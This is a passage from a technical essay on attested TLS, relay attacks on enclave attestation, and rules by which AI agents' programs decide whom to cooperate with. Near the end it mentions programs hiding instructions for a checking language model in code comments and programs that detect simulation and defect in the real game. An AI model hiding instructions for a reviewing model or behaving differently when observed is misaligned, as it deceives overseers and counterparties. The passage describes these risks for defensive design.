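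The third option is to complete an ordinary handshake and attest afterwards. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, use an existing TLS extension that lets either side request proof of identity at any time after the handshake. Column sends a request containing a value called the request context. Row replies with a certificate and evidence, a signature, and a closing check. The evidence contains this binder:

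```
binder = hash(public key, exporter("Attestation", request context))
```

The exporter is a TLS function that derives new values from the secrets of a finished handshake. Only the two ends of the connection can compute its output. Someone with separate connections to Row and Column would get a different value on each, so evidence made for one connection would fail on the other.

Each agent has to request evidence from the other and wait for a reply, so mutual attestation adds one round trip if they send their requests at the same time and two if they take turns. A round trip between continents takes around a tenth of a second, about as long as the Nitro enclaves took to produce evidence in Jin and colleagues' tests. This delay would matter to a high-frequency trader but probably not to two agents negotiating a purchase.

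| | Before: RA-TLS | During: early-attestation draft | After: exported authenticators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence contains | Hash of the enclave's public key | Binder from the public key and both Hello messages | Binder from the public key and a secret of the finished connection |
| Extra round trips | None | None | One or two |
| Mutual case | Each side presents an attested certificate | Both attest in one handshake, server first | Either side can request evidence first |
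| Fresh for each connection | No | Yes | Yes |

If attestation happens afterwards, an application might use the connection before attestation succeeds. Paul Wouters said at a November 2025 meeting that he could not see how formal analysis would show that an application waits, according to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues require attestation to finish before any application data flows. They also ban session resumption, a TLS shortcut for reopening an earlier connection, because an application might use the reopened connection before attestation finishes. A clique program can enforce the wait in its own code, which the counterpart can inspect.

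Attesting after the handshake is better suited to long-running connections. *When to Attest?*, a position paper on networks of small devices, recommends attesting during the handshake to admit a new device and afterwards for continuous assurance. In the exported-authenticators design, either side can request evidence again. Sheffer and colleagues' design lets the server ask the client for new evidence, but TLS has no equivalent way for the client to ask the server. Their draft discusses several remedies, including opening a new connection. Agents that play once and disconnect don't need to renew their evidence.

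### Diversion and relay

Two kinds of attack can defeat attested TLS even when the evidence is genuine. In a diversion attack, someone who controls the network redirects the client's connection to a different machine. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while its connection ends at another.

An attacker can divert a connection because attestation evidence identifies code, and many machines can run the same code. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura analyse this problem for attestation before and during the handshake in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026). If a diverted connection reaches a genuine clique program, Column still gets cooperation, though perhaps from the wrong business partner. The problem is worse if the attacker has extracted the attestation key from one machine, because that machine can then impersonate any counterpart whose connections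 the attacker can redirect. Sheffer and colleagues recommend combining attestation with ordinary certificates, so that Column checks both who the counterpart is and what code it runs.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises work on relay attacks that Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented at the ESORICS conference in September 2026. They used ProVerif, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network. They started from an existing model of TLS 1.3 and a version of attested TLS that already had a fix for diversion, so any attack they found would be a separate problem. In the model, the attacker can also learn the private key that the server's enclave uses for TLS.

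They tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection. The table combines the list in Sardar's slides (2026) with the uses that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues report.

| | What the server puts in its evidence | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random number from the client's TLS message | None listed |
| 2 | Separate random number that the client sends for attestation | None listed |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value TLS can compute from the client's first message | None listed |
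| 4 | Server's public key | None listed |
| 5 | Attestation number and early exporter | None listed |
| 6 | Attestation number and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's AI |
| 7 | Attestation number, early exporter and server's public key | An early version of an IETF draft that its authors later withdrew |

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues checked whether the client could link the evidence to three secrets of its connection: the Diffie–Hellman secret that the two sides compute from their one-time keys, the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages, and the key that encrypts the client's application data, which in a program game would include its move. Using ProVerif, they found relay attacks against all seven mechanisms. They conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to link the evidence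 to the application data key on its own.

The order in which TLS computes its keys makes the third link difficult. The application key depends on the whole handshake up to the server's last message, and the server's evidence is part of that handshake. To include the application key, the evidence would have to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself.

The seven mechanisms also use only public values or values that an attacker could pass along. Even the early exporter contains no secret unless the two sides already share a key. The TLS private key compensates for this as long as it stays inside the enclave, because only the enclave can then sign the handshake. If the key leaks, the evidence no longer shows which machine is at the other end. The vulnerability is listed in the public CVE catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, and the entry's title describes relay attacks on Cocos AI "via extracted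 ephemeral TLS keys". Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that exposed the memory of web servers.

The relay model covers only the server's attestation, and Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues make no claims about other configurations. Two clique programs need attestation in both directions. Unlike the server, the client can already compute the application key when it sends its evidence, because it does so after the server's last handshake message. A design could therefore in principle link the client's evidence to that key. A mutual protocol would still need its own proof, even if each direction is secure separately, because it also has to rule out attacks that use one side's evidence against the other.

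### The dispute over early attestation

Sheffer and colleagues answered the relay findings in the August version of their draft. They argue that a binder has to be unique to its connection but doesn't have to be secret. Their binder covers both Hello messages, including both one-time public keys. Someone who copied those messages couldn't complete the handshake without the one-time private keys. They conclude that their binder resists relays as well as one made with the exporter after the handshake.

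Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues disagree. They argue that the binder can't prevent relays because it contains no shared secret, and cite *Separate but Together* in support. Sheffer, Mihalcea, Deshpande and Fossati co-wrote both that paper and the early-attestation draft. Ritz and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the draft, agree with Sheffer's side that the connection-specific value behind a binder can be public.

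None of the seven mechanisms in the published analysis matches the August binder. The early exporter depends only on the client's first message, while the new binder also includes the server's random number and one-time key, so the ProVerif results don't settle whether the new binder is secure. Sheffer and colleagues have no proof and write that their design still needs formal validation. Their argument is persuasive if the enclave runs TLS itself and sees the real Hello messages, but weaker if the host runs TLS and passes values to the enclave for signing. The enclave then has to check that the binder contains its own public key, and this no longer protects against a host that has also obtained the private key. Such a host could defeat an exporter binder too, so running TLS inside the enclave may matter more than which binder it uses.

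Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also argue that supporting attestation both during and after the handshake adds complexity without a security benefit. Most applications need to attest repeatedly, they point out, which requires attestation after the handshake anyway. An application that needs to attest only once can do so immediately after the connection opens. Ritz and colleagues see a use for the combination when a device must prove itself before connecting and then at intervals.

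Vendors have mostly agreed with the critics. Cocos AI, whose platform runs joint computations in enclaves, published an account of the finding that lists Contrast, Meta's Private Processing, the Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept and its own product as vulnerable. The consortium's project declared its code vulnerable in July 2026 and archived it five days later. Privasys, which makes software for enclaves, archived its early-attestation code on 4 September and switched to attestation after the handshake. Later that month, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's AI vulnerable.

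Their draft lists 14 published vulnerability records, but there are fewer separate flaws. Three records describe the original Cocos AI vulnerability, and five describe missing links between evidence and connection in different pieces of Privasys software. At least one of the most severe is a more ordinary mistake that a better binder would not fix. Cocos AI's software could accept AMD evidence in which the field for chosen data, where the binder should be, was empty.

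The IETF's working group on Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) has to choose between the designs. Its charter forbids changes to existing TLS messages or to the way TLS derives its keys, and the first early-attestation proposal broke these limits. A revised version moved the evidence into an extension of the certificate message and separated the binder from TLS's key derivation. In a poll at the March 2026 session, which had 50 participants, seven people said they had read the latest early-attestation draft and 19 said they had not, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes.

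By late October 2026, the group had adopted only a document on security goals and use cases, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page. The chairs had said in March that the group would judge the competing designs against such a document once it adopted one. Both protocol drafts received new versions in September but remained individual proposals. Sheffer, Mihalcea, Fossati and Reddy co-wrote both the early-attestation draft and, with Sardar, the exported-authenticators draft.

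### What a relay would do to an agent

Outsiders usually carry out relay attacks, but in a program game Row's owner also has a motive. Suppose the owner runs the clique program in a genuine enclave and "always defect" on another machine. If a relay succeeds, Column checks the clique program's measurement but is connected to the program that always defects. Column cooperates and gets 0, and Row gets 5. This happens even though Column's program works as its author intended and the evidence would pass any check of its signature or measurement.

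The earlier calculation for forged evidence also applies here, with q as the probability that a relay succeeds. Row therefore gains by cheating once q is above 1/2. Column then averages 1 − q, which is 0.4 at q = 0.6, but would get 1 by always defecting.

Giving the genuine enclave the only key to Row's payment account doesn't help Column, because the enclave will not pay if the defector never sends it the deal.

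An owner who can extract the attestation key can forge evidence and doesn't need a relay. Relays matter when the attestation key is safe but the TLS key isn't. This is plausible because the chip's firmware or a special enclave protects the attestation key, while ordinary software inside the virtual machine usually generates the TLS key. A bug in that software could leak the TLS key without affecting the attestation key. Weak random numbers could also make the TLS key predictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give the example of some AMD Zen 5 processors, on which an instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They also warn that a copied or rolled-back random-number generator might repeat keys. A host that can restart its enclave from an earlier state might be able to cause this deliberately.

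An agent can reduce these risks by generating a new identity key for each game, running TLS inside the enclave, and treating missing evidence as a failed check. For two clique programs, attestation after the handshake currently looks like the best choice. It adds a round trip or two, and both sides of the dispute accept the exporter as a sound basis for the binder. But the formal analysis of this approach was still unfinished when Sardar, Fossati and colleagues published the July 2026 version of their draft.

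## Which programs should an agent agree to cooperate with?

A secure channel gives Column's enclave the measurement of the program at the other end, but Column's program still needs a rule for deciding which measurements to cooperate with. A narrow rule excludes programs that would have cooperated, while a broad one may accept a program that defects.

### The same program on both sides

The clique program has the narrowest useful rule, since it accepts only programs whose measurement matches its own. On SGX, it reads its own measurement with the EREPORT instruction. The processor supplies this value, so the host can't mislead the program about its own identity.

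The idea predates the use of SGX for agents. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) cites a protocol by Greveler, Justus and Löhr for copying a system between two machines with identical security chips, in which each machine checks the other against its own measurement.

Two agents can run identical programs and still play different roles, such as buyer and seller, if the program contains both roles and takes the role as an input. The measurement doesn't cover the role or the terms of the deal, so the evidence has to include them.

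Matching fails when the owners want different software or even different hardware. The same source code produces different measurements on SGX and SEV-SNP because the two systems measure different things.

### Why two programs cannot contain each other's hash

Suppose Row's owner wants to run program A and Column's owner wants to run program B. Each owner has read the other's code and is willing to cooperate with it. The obvious approach is to write B's hash into A and A's hash into B.

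But adding B's hash to A changes A's measurement. When B's developer adds the new measurement to B, B's measurement changes too, and the hash inside A is out of date. Correcting A changes its measurement again, and so on. The two hashes would have to satisfy both a = H(A, b) and b = H(B, a), and with 256-bit hashes a guess has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ of working.

One solution is to trust a program's signer instead of the program itself. A developer's public key can exist before the code does, so each program can contain the key of the other's developer. Chen and Zhang object that every enclave the developer has ever signed then passes the check, including old versions with known vulnerabilities. The objection is stronger in a program game, because the developer may be the opponent and could later sign a program that always defects. Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform for enclaves, uses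 the keys of outside auditors instead. This removes the conflict of interest, but both sides have to trust the auditors.

The owners can also keep the list of acceptable programs outside the measured code. Each enclave loads the list when it starts and puts a hash of it in its evidence:

```
if own_measurement in allowlist
   and verified_measurement(counterpart) in allowlist
   and verified_list_hash(counterpart) == hash(allowlist):
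    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Without the last comparison, Row's owner could load a list that leaves out Column's program. Row's enclave would then defect against Column while showing a measurement that Column accepts. Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese's *πRA* describes Zheng and Arden's Decent, a similar scheme in which enclaves send each other their lists and check that they match.

MAGE keeps the list inside the measured code and avoids the circle by using the way SGX computes a measurement. The hash function, SHA-256, works through its input in blocks and keeps a short running value, or state. Anyone who knows the state after the first part of a file, and has the rest of the file, can finish the hash without seeing the first part. Each developer therefore reserves a segment at the end of the program, computes the state just before that segment, and shares it with the others. All the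 developers then put the same table of states, T, in the reserved segment:

```
T = [state(A's code), state(B's code)]

measurement of A = finish(state(A's code), T)
measurement of B = finish(state(B's code), T)
```

The states don't depend on T, so there is no circular dependency. At run time, A looks up B's state in its own copy of T and continues the hash over T to get B's final measurement. In Chen and Zhang's prototype, this took about 22 microseconds with a one-page table, which holds up to 85 programs. The prototype needs a modified loader that always loads the table last, but Chen and Zhang also describe a slower version for ordinary loaders.

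A table T in the measured code is harder for an owner to tamper with than an outside list, but it also closes the group to new programs, because adding one changes T and therefore every member's measurement.

### Copies and machine-checked proofs

Lanckriet and colleagues built a formal language for protocols that use remote attestation and used it to compare MAGE with an idealised system in which programs can recognise one another. They proved that replacing the idealised system with MAGE gives an attacker no advantage, as long as the attacker in the idealised system may also run extra copies of the programs. Chen and Zhang had not mentioned this condition.

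MAGE can't distinguish two copies of the same enclave. In Lanckriet and colleagues' example, a program sends 5 the first time and 6 every time after that. A client that asks twice should never get 5 both times, but it will if its second request reaches a fresh copy.

The equivalent in a market would be an enclave whose code sells one exclusive licence and then refuses all other buyers. Its host could run two copies and sell two "exclusive" licences, and both buyers would see the correct measurement. An encrypted session ensures that a buyer deals with the same copy throughout, but the buyer still can't tell whether another copy is running. The buyers would have to compare their enclaves' public keys, or agree beforehand on a single key. The clique program has the same weakness, since every copy of it has the same measurement.

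*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a computer-checked proof about a small MAGE-style exchange. Enclave A signs the number 42 and hands it to untrusted code, which is supposed to carry it to enclave B. B checks that the signature came from A's code and concludes that the number must be 42. B then signs 43, and A checks it in the same way. The proof shows that neither enclave ever accepts a wrong number, whatever the untrusted code does.

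The reasoning looks circular because A's good behaviour depends on B's, and vice versa. Rousseau and colleagues handle this with a proof rule called Löb induction, which lets them assume the conclusion for later steps of the computation while proving it for the current one.

Their proof applies to a model of a capability machine, a processor on which software can use memory only through unforgeable tokens, and both enclaves run on that one machine. It doesn't cover SGX or a network. It also doesn't guarantee that the exchange finishes, because the untrusted code can drop a message.

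### Keeping a list up to date

An allowlist identifies exact binaries, so a program can fail to match it because of changes that have nothing to do with the game. For example, a new compiler version usually produces different machine code and therefore a different hash. Chen and Zhang note that even the order in which SGX loads an enclave's pages affects the measurement.

Suppose Row and Column both run version 1 of the clique program and earn 3 each per game. The developers then fix a bug in the program's networking code. The new version makes the same moves as the old one, but if only Row installs it, each enclave receives an unfamiliar measurement and defects, and both players earn 1.

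This gives each owner a reason to delay the patch. Let L be the average cost per game of running the unpatched version:

| | Column patches | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row patches** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 − L |
| **Row waits** | 1 − L, 1 | 3 − L, 3 − L |

Both owners do best if they patch together. But if Column waits, Row gets 3 − L by waiting and 1 by patching, so both waiting is also an equilibrium whenever L is at most 2. Two agents could stay on vulnerable software for a long time because neither wants to move first.

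Making the new version accept the old one is worse. Version 2 can contain version 1's hash, but version 1 can't recognise version 2 because it was finished before version 2's hash existed. If Row updates and Column doesn't, Row's program cooperates and Column's defects, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 5.

Keeping the list outside the code solves this if the owners make the changes in the right order. They first load a list containing both versions into both enclaves, then update the programs when convenient, and finally remove version 1 from the list. The enclaves should switch lists at an agreed point, such as after a set number of games, because they defect while their lists differ.

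Someone has to decide which programs go on the list. If Row's owner can change both copies alone, that owner can add a program that defects. If both owners must sign every change, an owner who has found a way to exploit an old version can block its removal. Entries that expire automatically would prevent this, but the enclaves would then need a clock that their hosts can't control. Decent includes a way to revoke enclaves while the system is running. MAGE doesn't support updates, because Chen and Zhang think that people should inspect a new version before trusting it. Changing one program in MAGE means rebuilding and redeploying all of them.

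### Accepting any program that provably cooperates

Lists of approved programs are hard to maintain because they identify each program by a hash of its code, but the agent cares about the program's behavior. Besides identity checks, *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes rules based on proof and on simulation, both of which can accept a program that isn't on a list.

The main proof-based rule is FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will. Critch and colleagues study a version that limits the proof to k characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other when k is large enough. When the researchers asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that both programs would fail to find a proof and would defect.

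The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If the programs verify this sentence, they will cooperate." Suppose the programs verify it. They can then verify that they will cooperate, and each is built to cooperate once it has verified that the other will, so the sentence is true. This argument is a proof of the sentence, and it is short enough for both programs to find, so they cooperate.

A program's default move matters a great deal. Critch and colleagues also consider the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart will defect. This friendlier-sounding program defects against a copy of itself, because the same argument now makes defection self-fulfilling.

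Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when FairBot meets this lenient program. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a specific proof system in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof always gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and the lenient program must cooperate. With the payoffs used here, FairBot gets 5 and the lenient program gets 0.

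Even specialists can misjudge these games. Critch and colleagues posed an "easy" exercise in which an unconditional cooperator meets a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They answered that both would cooperate, which Duclaux and colleagues refuted. An owner who writes a new proof-based rule should therefore prove how it behaves before staking money on it.

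To use such a rule, Column's enclave needs Row's source code, a way to link the source to Row's measurement, and a formal description of what the code does. It doesn't need a list, so a harmless patch causes no trouble as long as the new code is still easy to analyse. The enclave treats a program that would cooperate but is too tangled to analyse like a defector, so the rule rewards clear programming.

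The main obstacle is the proof search. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and Duclaux and colleagues still describe the computation as impractical. They worked out how their programs behave by proving theorems about them, using about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, mostly written by AI agents. Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If each program tries the right proof first, both finish in a fraction of a second. Row could therefore send a proof along with its evidence, and Column's enclave would only have to check the proof.

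Even then, an agent may be unable to prove that some cooperative programs will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its counterpart is a particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with FairBot only because its search fails. FairBot then has to prove that a search of length k fails, using a proof no longer than k. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists.

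### Running the counterpart

Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies what it does. Cooper and colleagues consider this approach more practical than searching for proofs, because it also works with programs that are hard to interpret.

The value of ε has to be low enough that nobody can profit from the unconditional cooperation. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a maximum of 2/3 for a game in which defecting against a cooperator pays 4. The limit is lower when it pays 5, as it does here. A counterpart that cooperates with probability x then averages

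1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

A counterpart that always cooperates (x = 1) averages 3, and one that always defects (x = 0) averages 1 + 4ε. Because a counterpart can also randomise, x = 1 gives the highest average only if ε is at most 1/3. The limit would be 1/2 if always cooperating and always defecting were the only options. At ε = 0.4, for example, a counterpart that cooperates five times in six averages slightly more than 3.

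In an enclave, this rule needs a copy of the counterpart that it can run, enough computing power to run it repeatedly, and random numbers that the host can't choose. Row's program could also detect when it is being simulated, cooperate then, and defect in the real game, because a program running inside Column's enclave can't get evidence from the processor with its own measurement. This problem doesn't come up in the theory.

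Both owners could solve this by running the same measured shell. The shell loads each owner's decision program, puts a hash of it in the evidence, and gives it only the counterpart's program and random numbers. The decision program then receives the same kinds of input in a simulation as in the real game.

With three players, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, which is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

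Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, so each layer of simulation has fewer rounds left than the one above it, and the process stops. Enclaves could use this method if they had a shared sequence that none of their hosts could influence.

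Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld shows that FairBot cooperates with the simulation program. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulation program does too, either by chance or by copying. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the simulation program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. Oesterheld obtains the same result for two other proof-based programs, one of which needs a small change to allow for the simulation program's occasional cooperation with defectors.

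The clique program is the exception because it defects against all of them. An agent could first check for a matching measurement, which is fast, and try a proof or a simulation only if the check fails. This hybrid would cooperate with its own copies and many other programs, but existing clique programs would still defect against it.

### Certified properties

An agent can also leave the analysis to a certifier, which examines a program and signs a statement such as "the program with this measurement cooperates with every program that has a valid certificate of this type, and defects against all others". Column's enclave then checks Row's measurement and the certifier's signature. The code contains the certifier's key and no hashes of other programs, so the circularity problem doesn't arise.

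In *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*, Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg distinguish three reasons to trust measured code. The checker may have analysed the code, a trusted third party may have endorsed it, or a trusted compiler may have turned it into a safer form. A certificate usually relies on a third party's endorsement. But a compiler that produced only programs with the certified property could also issue one, as long as the checker had evidence that this compiler had built the program.

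Certificates handle the patch problem well. When Row's owner installs version 2, the certifier issues a new certificate, and Column's unchanged program accepts it. Certificates also require little of the enclave, which only has to check a signature and a current list of revoked certificates.

The weak point is the certifier, who could make a mistake or take a bribe. An incorrect certificate does more damage than an incorrect entry on one owner's list, because every agent that trusts the certifier will accept it. Requiring signatures from several certifiers would reduce these risks. If the certificate includes a formal proof, the enclave can check the proof instead of trusting the certifier's judgement, although someone still has to confirm that the theorem describes the behaviour the owners want.

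### Threats and the choice of equilibrium

All these rules can support cooperation, but the same technology can also support threats. Ordinarily, a threat is empty if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. An attested program with sole control of the necessary keys will carry out such a threat anyway, and its owner can't call it off.

Suppose two companies, Row and Column, each earn 3 if they leave each other alone, and Row can spend 1 to wipe out Column's earnings. In a one-off game, Row has no reason to attack, because it would end up with 2 instead of 3. But if Row submits a program that attacks unless Column pays it 2, Column will pay, because it gets 1 by paying and 0 by refusing. Row then ends up with 5. This is a program equilibrium, and it leaves Column worse off than if neither side could make binding commitments.

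In another equilibrium, Column's program never pays and Row's program never threatens. If Row switches to the threatening program, Column still doesn't pay, the attack goes ahead, and Row gets 2 instead of 3. The outcome depends on which programs the owners expect each other to submit. Tennenholtz's theorem allows both equilibria, since it only guarantees each player their threat point, and Column's threat point in this game is 0.

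Evolution may sometimes lead to the better equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues' library of eight programs has equilibria with full cooperation, with full defection, and with a mix of three programs. In the mixed equilibrium, both players cooperate 11 times in 18 and each averages 1.5, compared with 2 under full cooperation. With full transparency, all their simulated populations reached full cooperation, and 97.5% still did with a larger library of ten programs. This is encouraging for agents that play many games and copy whatever works. It is less useful to two owners preparing for a single deal, and it comes from a game in which players could not extort each other.

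More flexible rules leave the owners with less to agree on, because their programs no longer need to be identical. FairBot and the simulation program still rely on both owners meaning the same thing by "cooperate", which is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. But if a buyer values an item at $100 and the seller at $60, any price in between benefits both. If one FairBot defines cooperation as trading at $65 and the other as trading at $95, neither will find a proof that the other cooperates, and they won't trade. The owners therefore still have to agree on a price, or on a rule such as splitting the difference, before they launch their enclaves.

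## Can an agent check a program it is not allowed to see?

Column's enclave needs Row's program in order to simulate it or prove anything about it, but Row's owner may have good reasons to withhold the code. The code might contain a pricing model that took years to build, or the highest price Row is willing to pay. It might also show how to exploit Row. For example, if Row's program gives in to threats only when refusing would cost more than $10,000, anyone who reads the code learns how large a threat to make.

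If Column sees only the program's measurement, these secrets stay private, but Column learns nothing about how the program behaves. Enclaves allow a middle option, in which a checking program reads the private code and releases only a verdict.

### A public checker for private code

Suppose Row wants to show that its private program p cooperates with any counterpart that has passed a certain check. The owners could proceed as follows:

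1. They agree on a checker V, which reads a program and outputs "pass" or "fail". Both owners read V's source code and compute its measurement.
2. Row starts V in an enclave and gives it p and a long random number r. Column sends a nonce.
3. V examines p. If p passes, the enclave requests evidence that covers the nonce, the word "pass" and h = hash(p, r).
4. Column checks the evidence, including V's measurement.
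5. To play, Row starts a public loader in an enclave. The loader loads p and r, recomputes h and includes it in its own evidence.
6. Column cooperates only if it accepts the loader's measurement and the two values of h match.

The loader ensures that the verdict applies to the private program that later plays, which only chooses the move. Because the loader's code is public, Column can also confirm that the loader allows no remote login and keeps the payment key inside the enclave.

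The random number stops Column from finding p by guessing. Without it, if p were a well-known program with one secret price between $1 and $1,000, Column could hash all 1,000 versions and see which one matched.

In *Confidential Computing Proofs*, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues compare this kind of evidence with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than the computation it describes, while recent enclaves add less than 10% to the running time. A laptop verified compressed SGX evidence in 27 milliseconds and SEV-SNP evidence in 13. But enclave evidence can be trusted only as far as the hardware can. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and the error goes undetected, the enclave may sign a false verdict, whereas a zero-knowledge proof with the same fault would fail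 to verify.

### From sealed safes to sealed glass

The economist Robin Hanson described an early version of this idea in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of simulated human minds. Short-lived copies of two parties enter a sealed computer that both parties have to trust. The copies examine each other's secrets and send out a very short report, such as whether to sign a contract. The computer then erases everything else.

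A later proposal on an internet forum replaces the computer with fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Row encrypts its code and sends it to Column, who runs a checker on it. The checker signs its verdict with Column's key, but the result is still encrypted, so Column has to send it back to Row. Row decrypts it, makes sure it contains only a verdict, and returns it. Column recognises its own signature, so it knows Row didn't invent the verdict.

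Row can't tell which checker Column ran, so Column could check whether Row gives in to a $10,000 threat, and Row would unknowingly decrypt the answer. The signature could leak even more, because many schemes allow several valid signatures on one message, and Column's checker could pick one that encodes part of Row's code. Homomorphic encryption is also very slow, and the protocol doesn't show that Row will run the code it submitted.

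If a public checker runs in an enclave, Row can read the test beforehand and the hardware signs the result. The enclave may not even have to keep Row's code secret. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model called the transparent enclave, in which the host can see everything except the hardware's signing key. The model accounts for side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing and power use. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr) explains that transparent enclaves can still support zero-knowledge proofs.

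This works when Row hosts the checker because anything that leaks goes to Row, who already has the program. It stops working if the enclave also contains something Row must not see, such as Column's private tests. If Column hosts the checker, Row's code stays secret only if the enclave doesn't leak.

### Private programs and private tests

AI audits have this two-sided problem. A developer wants to protect its model's weights, and an auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both parties check an enclave's evidence and then send the enclave their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases one overall result, along with hashes of the model, the audit code and the data. When the developer later offers the model to users, a second enclave compares the model's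 hash with the audited one and runs only if they match.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters on a Nitro enclave. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80. The same number of tokens cost $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, which produced 202 tokens per second. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclave-capable graphics processors to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. Small game-playing programs would avoid most of this overhead.

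Secret tests are harder to game. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* keeps its scoring rules private because applicants who knew them could tailor their applications to them. Similarly, Row could tailor its program to any tests it knew in advance.

As a compromise, Row can commit to h first, and the enclave can then draw random tests from a published range. If p defects in 1% of situations, 500 tests will catch it with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The tests will almost certainly miss a program that defects only when it receives a secret password, so V has to analyse the code as well as run it. A language model could do the analysis, but Row might hide instructions to the model in the code's comments. The grant-evaluation design faces the same risk from applicants' documents, so it strips out hidden text and records what it removed.

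### What no checker can decide

No checker can classify every program correctly. Suppose V always stops and is supposed to determine whether any given program cooperates. Row can include a copy of V in this program:

```
if V(this_program) == "cooperates":
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

Any answer V gives about this program is wrong. The program stops whenever V does, so the problem remains even if the owners allow only programs that stop. More generally, Rice's theorem rules out a perfect checker for every non-trivial property of program behaviour.

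However, passing a defector is a worse error than failing a cooperator, because Column loses the game in the first case and Row only loses a deal in the second. V can therefore be safe for Column if "fail" means that V couldn't establish that the program cooperates. V would fail the program above, which would then cooperate, and nobody would exploit Column.

As with FairBot, Row can supply a proof for V to check. In software security, this is called proof-carrying code. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a related approach to verify compiled programs. Untrusted tools analyse a program and produce claims about each instruction, and a small validator inside an enclave checks the claims. Checking that a program stays within its own region of memory took about 600 extra lines of code, and checking for a defence against one hardware attack took about 80. The part that users have to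 trust for the memory check was 72% smaller than in an earlier verifier.

AGORA publishes the remaining logical problems and pays outsiders to look for bugs. Publishing those problems would reveal facts about a private program's code, but its owner could do the search on their own computer and submit a finished proof to the enclave. The two properties that Chen and colleagues tested are also much simpler than cooperation by a large neural network.

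### What a verdict gives away

A useful verdict must have at least two possible values, so it can leak one bit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If Column was already 99% sure that Row's program would pass, the verdict carries only 0.08 bits on average. A program file may contain millions of bits, so one verdict can reveal very little of a pricing model, but it could reveal the fact that matters most in a negotiation.

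Column can learn more about Row's program by asking repeated questions. Suppose the program contains a maximum price, equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, and Column may ask whether the program would pay a given amount. If Column must submit all its questions in advance, n questions divide the range into at most n + 1 groups. If it can choose each question after seeing the last answer, it can halve the range each time and distinguish 2ⁿ groups.

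| Questions | Bits learned, fixed list | Prices left, fixed list | Bits learned, adaptive | Prices left, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| 3 | 2 | 256 | 3 | 128 |
| 7 | 3 | 128 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | about 3.5 | about 93 | 10 | 1 |

Column can learn the exact price with ten questions if it chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Making Column fix its list of questions in advance helps hide the price only because of the kind of question allowed here. If Column could ask for individual binary digits of the price, ten questions fixed in advance would reveal it too.

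A verdict with k possible values can leak up to log₂ k bits per question, or n log₂ k bits over n questions. A dishonest author could also send four more bits per answer by making V respond after one of 16 distinguishable delays, so the enclave should always answer after the same delay.

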